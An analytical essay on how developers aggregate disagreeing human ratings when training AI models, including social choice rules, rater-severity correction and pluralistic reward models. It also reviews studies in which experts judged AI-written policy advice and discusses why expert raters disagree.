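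Social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, offers other rules. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite them for the view that aggregation is a normative choice rather than a neutral step. The three camps support this view, because the result depends on the rule. C wins if only first choices count, in a run-off after V drops out, and under a rule that picks the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. Counting the pairings each answer wins produces a three-way tie. The Borda count picks B, which is also defensible, since 75 percent of raters rank B first or second, a larger share than for either of the others.

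All of these results are calculated correctly, so someone has to choose a rule and give a reason. Developers who use the usual training method choose one by default and rule out some alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the share of raters who prefer each answer in each pair is enough to count pairwise wins or find the smallest worst defeat. But among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count (or a rescaled version of it) can be calculated from those shares alone. A developer who wants to count first choices generally has to keep the raters' whole rankings instead of splitting them into anonymous pairs.

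### Correcting for harsh raters

Some disagreement has nothing to do with housing. One rater's 4 out of 7 may be another's 6, and when they mark different answers, the answers of the harsher rater suffer. Exam boards have long had this problem with essays, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their standard remedies, the many-facet Rasch model. For each step up the scale, say from 4 to 5, the model sets

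ln(P(5) / P(4)) = quality of the answer − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for this step

The computer estimates all four terms together. Each rater has their own thresholds, which show which raters rarely give scores outside the middle of the scale.

The correction works only if raters mark some of the same answers. Suppose one rater gives the permits answer 6 and another gives the cap answer 4. These marks alone don't show whether the permits answer is better or the second rater is harsher. If the two raters had also given the voucher answer 6 and 4 respectively, the two-point gap would suggest that the second rater is harsher, and the corrected scores for the permits and cap answers would be about equal. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per answer as an example of suitable replication, but warn that even this isn't enough if separate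 groups of raters never mark the same answers.

They tried the model on data from OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters marked summaries of news articles on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 had the highest raw average of any language model. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Unusually severe raters had marked the summaries from one of those two models.

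This shows that the ranking depends on who did the marking, but the new ranking may not be the right one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call the work a proof of concept, fitted the model separately for each source because a version covering all the sources could not be estimated. A rater's severity is always relative to other raters, so it is unclear what puts the corrected scores for 19 sources on a common scale.

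Simple severity isn't a problem for preference judgements, because a harsh rater who would give the cap answer 3 and the permits answer 2 still prefers the cap answer. Correcting for severity is useful for numerical marks and rubrics, but it could also do harm. A rater who dislikes rent control and happens to see mostly answers in favour of it will look severe, and the model will then remove a political objection as if it were a habit of marking.

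### Predicting a range, choosing a jury, protecting the worst-off

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the pooled choices but change the reward model to output a spread of possible scores for each answer, for example a mean and a standard deviation. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the chance that a random draw from A's spread is higher than one from B's. An answer that wins and loses unpredictably gets a wide spread.

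They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. At first the reward models could guess the criterion from the prompt. To hide it properly, the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tried the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher:

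| Reward model trained on both criteria | Preferred the harmful reply | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicted range (ten score levels), without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its range, not from the range alone. This penalises replies that look good by one standard and terrible by another. The method also detected that something was missing from the data. In one version, the text of the reply explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent for a mix of the two.

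This kind of caution makes sense for requests to do harm, but for policy advice it might favour answers that say little. Suppose the cap answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and an answer that recommends nothing has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At the bottom 1 percent, the cap answer scores about −1.3 and the other about −0.2, so the developer would train the model to recommend nothing. The developer also can't tell from a wide range why raters differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both carelessness and conflicting values as hidden context, and their method does not try to separate them.

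Another approach is to predict what each rater would choose, and then decide whose predicted choices to count. Gordon and colleagues called this jury learning in 2022. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits such models with recovering minority views that a majority vote loses. The council could ask for a jury that matches the city's tenants and owners, even if the developer's raters don't. Someone still has to make the political choice of who sits on the jury, but the method makes that choice visible. A jury with four members from each of the three camps would end in a tie, so the outcome would depend on which camp got an extra seat. The developer also has to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person to predict the rest.

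A developer can also train the model on the score of whichever group likes an answer least. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version of this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Rankings are not enough here, because each of the three answers is some camp's last choice. Suppose the camps had given marks out of ten instead:

| Camp | C | B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 35% | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 25% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
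| Average over all raters | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Lowest mark from any camp | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Building subsidies have a slightly higher average, but vouchers win under the worst-off rule because no camp rates them very low. That rule may be practical for a council that fears a referendum, but it treats one camp's 4 as comparable with another's, when the camps may use the scale differently. It also gives a small group a great deal of power, and its result depends on how the developer draws the groups. Group scores are also less precise because each comes from fewer raters. If 100 raters split 60 to 40, the 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For a group of 25 it is about 10, so the lowest group score will often be low by chance.

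### Does the rule change the trained model?

These arguments are mostly theoretical. Ali and colleagues trained models to test whether the way disagreement is handled matters in practice. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they gave differing ratings to about 85 percent of them. The researchers generated the replies with a model that had no safety training, so that raters would find some of them objectionable.

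They then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the results:

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
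| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information and that treating it as noise weakens training. They emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Part of that difference may be due to the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but keeping only one per reply leaves at most 1,761. Only about one reply in seven had unanimous ratings, so the weak result for unanimity could simply be due to having little data left to train on.

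Averaging did much better than taking one rater's rating, and the amount of data can't easily explain the difference, since both methods leave one label per reply. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating. Because an average is a single score, this is evidence against majority votes and discarding disputed items, but not against single scores. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents its raters better. Almost everyone considers less toxicity an improvement, but no position on rent caps has that much agreement.

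Chua and colleagues tested whether raters really think that only one answer is right. Twenty Malaysians judged three AI responses to each of 107 prompts on local matters such as religion, language and labour, with three people per prompt. They could accept as many of the responses as they liked, and gave a short reason each time. On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up "hidden consensus", because a method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard them. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for instance, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national language and business practice.

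The 79 percent figure could reflect general tolerance rather than shared judgement. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses, and if each of them had accepted 65 percent at random, more than one response would have reached a majority on about 80 percent of the prompts. This doesn't show that they were guessing, and their written reasons suggest that they weren't. Chua and colleagues also report that response A won on 57 prompts and response C on 14, although nearly as many prompts had a majority for C as for A. On 44 prompts there was no unique winner, so these counts depend on how the researchers broke ties.

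Their main complaint also applies less to reward models than to a method that stores only a winner. A reward model scores every answer, so a close runner-up keeps a score close to the winner's. That closeness is lost later, when the developer trains the language model to seek the highest score. In the three-camp example, B leads C by only 0.067, but enough training could turn that lead into a strong habit of recommending subsidies. The study does show that people often mark several answers as acceptable when the form allows it, which a forced choice between two answers conceals.

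Some of the disagreement a developer may want to preserve comes from the rating format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies twice, once by marking each reply from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. Two students judged each pair. They agreed on the better reply about as often under both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for the marks and 0.40 for the choices, so the results don't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But only about a quarter of the items that caused serious disagreement under one format also did so under the other, and students' choices matched their own marks just 60 percent of the time. A split over the cap answer may therefore partly reflect the rating format the developer chose.

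### The case for one score

The strongest practical argument for a single score is that a model has to give some reply. If a council asks about rent caps, the model can't answer with a table showing what percentage of raters belong to each of three camps, and any procedure that ends in one reply has ranked the possible replies somehow. Critics of a single score face a further difficulty when majority preferences form a cycle, because whichever reply the model gives, a majority of raters would prefer a different one.

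One score is also simple to produce and fairly stable. The developer doesn't need to record who the raters are, decide which groups matter or collect repeated judgements from the same person. Errors in different directions cancel out, and all the data goes into one estimate instead of being split among several. Ali and colleagues' results fit this defence reasonably well, because plain averaging came close to the best method they tried.

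But the council doesn't need the same reply as everybody else. Ali and colleagues describe proposals by Sorensen and colleagues for models that users can steer towards a perspective, or that offer several reasonable responses. An answer could recommend the cap if the council cares most about keeping current tenants in their homes, and subsidies if it cares most about people who can't find a home at all, with the evidence for each. That is more useful than an answer that recommends nothing, and raters from all three camps might agree on whether it was done well. A developer could still reduce their judgements to one number, which would depend more on the analysis and less on which policy the raters like.

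## What experts found when they rated policy writing by AI

A few researchers have asked experts, such as retired officials and social security scholars, to judge policy texts written by AI. Some found the texts of little use without a human editor, while others preferred them to the work of published experts. Much of that difference comes from the age of the models and what the raters were shown.

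### Notes by machines, by people and by both

Officials write briefing notes to explain a problem to a decision-maker and recommend what to do, which is close to what the Santa Barbara council would want from a model. *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (Safaei and Longo, 2024) compared notes written by a language model, notes written by people, and notes written by a model and then edited by people. Two panels of retired senior public servants scored the notes with a rubric, and only one panel knew that AI was involved. Safaei and Longo concluded that the technology could not produce useful briefings on its own, although the panels' comments suggested that its notes might supplement human analysts' work.

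Safaei (2021) described the experiment before the article appeared, in a master's thesis with the same title. The thesis's keywords include GPT-2, which OpenAI released three years before ChatGPT. Results for GPT-2 have almost no bearing on the models a council can use today.

The design has aged better. Safaei asked the panels to read each note as a senior decision-maker would, such as a deputy minister (the top official in a Canadian government department). Someone in that position needs to know what could go wrong, so a panel reading rent-cap notes this way would probably notice if one left out a referendum. The panels also marked the human notes with the same rubric, which provides a baseline for the AI notes' marks.

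The edited notes are the closest to how an analyst would use a model, but a good mark for one is hard to interpret without a record of what the editor changed. The mark mostly reflects the model's work if the editor only corrected the state's rent limit and moved two sentences, but it reflects the editor's judgement if they replaced the recommendation.

Benson (2023) was the only rater in *Exploring the Potential of Customized AI Chatbots in Food Policy Research*. He had worked on food policy for more than twenty years, and he built a chatbot from about two dozen reports and policy documents that he had helped to produce. He put the same policy questions to it and to other AI tools. He found them useful for summarising research and for "first cut" information, but thought they needed to be more specific before policymakers would find them credible. With only one rater, the study could not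 measure agreement between raters, and Benson knew which tool had produced each answer. But he also knew the chatbot's source documents better than almost any other rater could, so he was well placed to catch a misreported finding. He expected detailed, country-specific advice to remain a job for human experts for the foreseeable future, which was reasonable given the tools he had in December 2023.

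### A contest with published researchers

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, compared policy recommendations from two models with those of published scholars. They took all 61 papers that the *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024, dropped those with no new evidence or with thin recommendations, and drew ten of the remaining 28. The ten papers covered subjects such as pensions, care for the elderly and insurance for delivery riders. The researchers removed the recommendations from each paper, gave the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and asked each to propose its own policies with web search switched off.

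Three experts read each paper without its recommendations and ranked three unlabelled sets: one from each model and one from the paper's human researchers. They could declare ties and had to write down the strengths and weaknesses of each set. Ke and colleagues deliberately gave them no criteria, because a fixed list might have steered the result. After averaging the experts' rankings, they counted the places as follows:

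| Author of the recommendations | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Human researchers | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Ten papers are few, so DeepSeek's true rate of first places could be well below 90 percent. A common way to express this doubt is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed 0.9:

|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

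The lowest p that satisfies this is 0.596 and the highest is 0.982, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 60 to 98 percent. Luck is still a poor explanation for the order, because if all three sets were equally good and there were no ties, DeepSeek would come first on nine or more papers only about once in 2,800 such experiments. The interval assumes that the results for the ten papers are independent, but the same three experts ranked them all. A shared preference for a certain kind of text could have affected every result.

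The bigger problem is how Ke and colleagues hid who wrote each answer. The models had written bullet points and the researchers had written paragraphs, so experts could easily have told them apart. Ke and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1, the winning model, condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points. A separate group of experts compared the two versions and corrected changes of meaning. But even a faithful summary can lose reasons, examples and qualifications, and nobody condensed the models' answers. Ke and colleagues could have used a model outside the contest to shorten all three sets, or had a second group rank the unedited originals.

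One pair of texts shows what may have impressed the experts. Under DeepSeek's proposal for the delivery riders, workers earning less than 60 percent of the local average wage would pay pension contributions on a reduced base of 40 to 50 percent, and platforms that evade their duties would pay fines of two to three times the unpaid contributions. The condensed human text contained broader measures and had nothing under four of the ten headings in Ke and colleagues' comparison, including feasibility and the timetable.

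Ke and colleagues fairly credit DeepSeek with being easier to act on, but precise numbers can look calculated when nobody has calculated them. DeepSeek's text also included the claim that the cost was controllable because more people would join the insurance scheme, with no estimate of how many. Yet Ke and colleagues conclude that the models have significant limitations in controlling fiscal risks and balancing the interests of different groups. The council could face the same problem. An answer that sets a cap of 2.2 percent and a fine of $500 looks more finished than one that recommends a moderate cap with penalties, even if neither author has worked out what landlords would do.

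The ranking table also doesn't show how much the three experts agreed. Ke and colleagues gave one point for first place, two for second and three for third, then ranked the averages, which amounts to a Borda count. Two experts could have put DeepSeek first, the researchers second and GPT-4o third, while the other put GPT-4o first, the researchers second and DeepSeek third. DeepSeek would then average 1.67, the researchers 2.00 and GPT-4o 2.33, and the table would look the same as if all three experts had agreed.

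### High marks without a human score

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, tested a narrower task. They collected 110 reports on British care homes, American foster care and serious incidents involving children in Britain. Two people extracted passages of evidence from each report, along with the recommendation its writers had drawn from each passage. The resulting dataset is called PubRec-Bench. The models received only the evidence and had to write a recommendation.

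The texts are short. One human-written recommendation is that social work services should ensure annual reviews of care-home residents by clarifying responsibilities and timescales. Subject experts designed the better of the two prompts, which requested a concise recommendation without context or rationale. The task therefore leaves out most of what the council would need, such as a comparison of options or who would be worse off.

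The raters had experience of government policymaking, and Edwards and colleagues selected them by interview. They marked 240 recommendations by GPT-4o from 1 to 3 on four criteria, and said yes or no to whether each was actionable, meaning that someone could implement it as part of a policy. They saw the human recommendation as well and had to judge how closely the model's matched it, so the design did not hide which text was the machine's. The results were as follows when the model had no example to imitate:

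| Criterion | British care homes | American foster care | British child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Coherence | 2.89 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| Relevance to the evidence | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Match with the human recommendation | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| Actionable | 60% | 58% | 60% |

An average of 2.97 out of 3 means at least 97 percent of the marks were 3s. If the experts had marked only the writing, GPT-4o would have looked almost perfect, but a criterion on which nearly every text gets full marks can't separate good advice from adequate advice. The answers on actionability are more informative. For example, "The council should work with landlords and tenants to protect affordable housing" is fluent, coherent and relevant to the evidence on rents, but it contains no specific action for anyone to take.

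The experts did not score the human recommendations, so nobody can tell whether 60 percent is a bad result. Edwards and colleagues write that recommendations in such reports are often of poor quality. If the experts had called half of the human recommendations actionable, GPT-4o would have scored higher.

Edwards and colleagues also suggest that the model invented very little, because the experts found its recommendations relevant and often practical. Neither criterion measures whether a statement is true. For example, a proposal for city inspectors to fine landlords could fit the evidence well even if the inspectors had no power to issue fines. Edwards and colleagues list feasibility in a particular institution among the criteria that future work could add.

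The number of raters is unclear too. According to the method description and the appendix, there were five experts, and each recommendation went to all of them. But when comparing human marks with automatic scores, Edwards and colleagues say they averaged the marks of "the two annotators", and they do not explain the difference. If raters' errors are independent, an average of five marks is about 1.6 times as precise as an average of two. Edwards and colleagues report relatively low agreement between the experts but give no coefficient. Nearly all marks were 3, so a coefficient would be hard to interpret without their distribution.

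### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, reports how often its expert graders agreed. Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks, each of which takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, graders from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by people, and explained their rankings. Each comparison took them more than an hour.

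Two graders agreed on 71 percent of comparisons, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 if chance alone would produce agreement on half of them. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed 73 percent of the time, so professional knowledge and an hour of reading did not produce visibly higher agreement. Similar agreement doesn't show that the two sets of judgements are equally good, because the texts were different, and choosing between two competent reports may be harder than choosing between a competent chatbot reply and a confused one.

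The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found that Claude stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. A council making a decision on rents might prefer the more accurate model even if its slides looked worse, but it could not identify that model from the overall ranking alone.

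GPT-5 was also instructed to check its work for errors and look at its pages as images. Graders' preference for its work then rose by five percentage points. Part of the gain probably came from presentation, because over half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares, and the new instructions eliminated them all.

These figures describe professional documents in general. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations in each sector by total wages and by how much of the work is done on a computer, not by how closely it resembles policy analysis, though some of their experts had worked for the US Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission. Every task also came with full instructions and the necessary files, and the models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. A council that asks whether to cap rents hasn't said which tenants it most wants to protect,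 how much it can spend on enforcement or whether it would accept less new building. GDPval doesn't test whether a model can find these things out, which is a large part of an analyst's job.

### Who the raters think wrote it

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognised some models by their style, even with the names removed. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who guesses the source could, without noticing, rate Claude higher because they expect it to be good, or rate an answer lower because they dislike machine writing.

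Safaei and Longo's two panels offer a way to measure this kind of prejudice. Suppose the panel that knew about the AI marked the machine's notes half a point lower than the other panel did. Its members might be prejudiced, or they might be harsher markers. If they also marked the human notes half a point lower, harshness would be the more likely explanation. But prejudice could also lower both sets of marks, because raters who know that a machine wrote some of the notes, but not which ones, may grow suspicious of them all.

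Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, used random assignment to deal with the problem. They work for or with CGIAR, a group of agricultural research centres that includes the International Food Policy Research Institute, whose mailing lists they used to recruit 366 readers in eleven countries. Over 80 percent of the readers had at least a master's degree. Each read a blog post about food systems research, written by either researchers or ChatGPT-4, and was told, truthfully or falsely, who had written it. This made four groups of about 92 people. A research assistant added figures to the AI posts and checked them for glaring errors. The AI posts were within 60 words of the length of the human ones.

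Readers rated the AI posts slightly lower than the human ones, but the gap nearly disappeared when they knew that AI had written the post. Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers were uneasy about not knowing how a text was written, and that disclosure removed the doubt. They found no difference in whether readers expected to share the post or look up the research.

Both findings are weak. They are significant only at the 10 percent level, so if there were no real effect, a gap that large would still appear by chance in up to one experiment in ten. By a simple calculation, groups of 92 could reliably detect an effect of disclosure on the gap between AI and human posts only if it were at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a single sentence above a blog post. The AI statement also said that the researchers had reviewed and edited the text and took full responsibility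 for it, while the statement about human authorship made no such promise. Some human posts carried the AI statement too, so a general liking for it would cancel out, but the promise may have reassured readers more when the text already seemed machine-written.

The AI posts also scored better on a formula that estimates the school grade a reader needs to follow a text. In an earlier version of the paper, Breisinger, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) called the AI posts "objectively of higher quality". In the 2026 article they call them only "objectively more accessible", which is the safer claim. Keenan and colleagues suspect that their well-educated readers preferred slightly more technical writing. A council housing officer might likewise prefer a slightly more technical answer about rent caps to one written for the general public.

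### The age of the scores

Studies take long enough that the models are often out of date on publication:

| Study | Models that experts or readers judged | Raters | Did raters know who wrote the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and Longo | Probably GPT-2 | Two panels of retired officials | One panel knew that AI was involved |
| Benson | Chatbots of 2023 | One food policy researcher | Yes |
| Keenan and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 366 readers of policy research | They received a true or false statement at random |
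| Ke and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | Three social security experts | No |
| Edwards and colleagues | GPT-4o | Five experts, or possibly two | Yes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Professionals from the same occupation | No, but style may have given some away |

Keenan and colleagues ran their survey between October 2023 and March 2024 and published it in 2026. Edwards and colleagues also published in 2026, but their experts judged GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o was the weakest model in Ke and colleagues' contest, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's leading models improved roughly linearly over time on the study's tasks. All the models in the table have since been replaced by newer ones, which may give actionable recommendations far more than 60 percent of the time, but experts would have to rate them to find out.

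Some of the lessons apply just as much to a study of this year's models. Raters can give nearly full marks for coherence to advice that nobody can act on, and an editor can weaken a rival's text while trying to make a comparison fair.

### A judgement of the document

Governments judge the quality of their own advice in much the same way. *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025), from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sets out 17 elements of good advice under four headings: context, analysis, advice and action. Every government agency must report on the quality of its advice, and panels assess a random sample of its papers to decide whether they are fit for purpose.

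An agency with such a panel could test a model cheaply by mixing a few AI-written papers into the sample. The panel would judge both kinds by the same standard, providing the human baseline that PubRec-Bench lacks. The agency would still have to hide which papers were AI-written without having a competing model edit the human ones.

But the marks would still measure only the quality of the papers. Yeabsley (2025), a former New Zealand public servant, looked at average scores from two sets of such assessments covering 16 years and found little sign of lasting improvement. He argues that good written advice leads to good decisions, which is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. New Zealand's policies could have become better or worse while the papers' average mark stayed the same. The papers could also have improved without scoring higher if the panels became stricter.

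The studies of AI writing have the same limit. Ke and colleagues' experts preferred DeepSeek's plan for delivery riders after reading it, but they had not seen any platform pay contributions under it. When Edwards and colleagues' experts called a recommendation actionable, they were predicting that an agency could carry it out. Keenan and colleagues asked readers whether they would look up the research, not whether they later did.

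It still makes sense to judge the document, because it is what the decision-maker receives and a single result is a poor test of advice. Rents in Santa Barbara could fall because a large employer left, and a sensible rent cap could fail because the city never hired anyone to enforce it.

An agency could, though, test whether the marks predict later outcomes by keeping the marks for many documents and returning to those documents a year or two later. The studies above measured only marks, rankings or stated intentions.

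## Why experts disagree about policy analysis

The only evidence that DeepSeek's recommendations were better than those of published researchers was that three experts preferred them. Treating such a verdict as the correct answer depends on three premises:

1. Experts know the field.
2. Their knowledge leads them to similar judgements of the same answer.
3. When people who know a field agree, they are probably right.

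If all three are true, a developer can pool the judgements of several housing experts and take the result as the truth about which rent-cap answer is better.

A rater may be an expert on only part of a policy answer. An economist who has studied rent control for years may know nothing about referendums in California, and a housing lawyer may not know how landlords respond to a cap. A council considering rent control needs both, and also someone who knows whether the city has the staff to enforce the rules. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. The scoring criteria included the size of the market and whether customers needed the product, but three of the experts were researchers in language processing and six worked in IT, so their expertise covered only part of what they scored.

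The second premise is in some doubt, because GDPval's graders all judged work from their own occupation and still agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons. A developer can't tell whether this disagreement matters without knowing why it occurred.

### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose two housing experts read the answer that recommends a cap. One gives it 6 out of 7 and the other gives it 3. There are at least five possible reasons:

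| Source | Why the marks differ | What would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One expert misread "60 percent of inflation" as "60 percent a year" | Reading the sentence again |
| Uncertain evidence | One expects landlords to withdraw many flats, the other expects few | Better data on landlords in similar cities |
| Different methods | One trusts comparisons of capped and exempt buildings, the other only comparisons of whole cities | Agreeing on a method, or showing the results of both |
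| Different standards of good advice | One wants a firm recommendation, the other wants options with their costs | Asking the council which it wants |
| Different values | One gives more weight to current tenants, the other to people looking for a home | A decision about whose interests count for more, which no further evidence can supply |

A disagreement is about values if it would remain after the experts had settled the other four.

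Averaging experts' ratings makes sense for the first two sources of disagreement, where mistakes can cancel out. But if one expert marks an answer down for making a recommendation and another marks it up for the same reason, the average reflects neither expert's standard.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

The most detailed recent test of the second premise comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with a written description of each score. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated the replies independently, without knowing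 which model wrote each one.

Their agreement was poor on every factor. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three. A common guideline calls values below 0.40 poor and values of 0.75 or more excellent. The last column is a calculation from the first, and shows how many such psychiatrists it would take for their average to reach 0.75:

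| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

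Jafari and colleagues say that a larger pool of raters can't resolve this kind of disagreement. It could make the average steadier, as the last column shows. But a steady average from 32 psychiatrists would still reflect the views those 32 happened to hold, and a different mix of psychiatrists could produce a different average.

The experts' marks varied most for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with average deviations of 0.602 and 0.598 points on a five-point scale. (The paper's abstract lists suicide and self-harm first, but hallucinations are slightly higher in its table.) The marks varied least for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, at 0.461. It is worrying that experts disagreed more where a bad reply could lead to a death, but the gap is only about 0.14 points, and they disagreed a good deal on every topic.

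The experts agreed least on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of what an AI can do. Expert C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 replies (92 percent) a 2, while Expert A used 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases. That is close to C's overall rate, so A's mark made almost no difference to C's. C was hardly ranking the replies at all, rather than ranking them in the opposite order to A. The ICC used here counts such constant strictness as disagreement, but strictness hardly affects preference judgements. Experts who compared answers in pairs might therefore agree more than these figures suggest, though the study didn't test that.

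In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their criteria. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. Expert C cared most about cultural context. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

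A better rubric could remove part of the dispute over boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues call an irreducible conflict of norms. Raters could record separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how many points each item deserves, but that disagreement would be visible in the weights instead of hidden in their scores of 4 and 2.

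There are also reasons to doubt that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent philosophy. They gave their explanations after finishing the ratings, so they may have made sense of their habits in hindsight. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, and none rated the same reply twice, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits or from inconsistency. The paper also describes the rubric as making 5 the best mark on every factor, but in its results a high mark on the harm scales means more harm. Expert C gave the highest marks for harm, averaging more than 4.7 on both factors. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C found the replies most dangerous, which fits C's strictness elsewhere. If 5 was the best mark, C found them safest, which fits that strictness much less well.

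Raters didn't judge all eight factors separately either. Their marks for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, although a severe harm can be very unlikely. Experts using a policy rubric with separate scores for predicted effects and feasibility might likewise base both scores on whether they like the plan.

The psychiatrists' coefficients don't show how much policy experts would agree. They had to imagine the person behind a short message, whereas someone rating advice to Santa Barbara can look up the city's rents, its budget and the state law. More of a policy answer can also be checked, but that may help less than expected, since the psychiatrists had an ICC of only 0.20 on correctness, which was supposed to mean conformity with clinical evidence. Some of the difficulties they described also apply to a rent cap. Its effects take years to appear, and it may suit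 one city and harm another. So the study is a good reason to measure agreement among policy experts before relying on their ratings.

### Criteria that experts state and criteria they use

Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts what standards they applied. The experts described their backgrounds, explained how they scored each criterion, and gave reasons for their scores on some examples. The researchers then used model editing, which makes small targeted changes inside a model, to make a language model score proposals as a particular expert would. They first used only the expert's background, then added the expert's stated criteria.

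Adding the criteria made the model's scores match the expert's less often for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and helped for one. The average loss was about 3 percentage points, from a starting rate of 20 to 39 percent exact matches. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that the questionnaires recorded later rationalisations. Both are plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the study used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and an existing editing method designed mainly for changing facts. A newer and larger model that simply read the criteria might have made better use of them.

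Experts also scored some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same; 25 percent fell by one point and 37.5 percent rose by one. If experts change their own scores this often, two different experts can't be expected to match exactly. But no score moved by more than one point, and all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the result could come from as few as eight scores.

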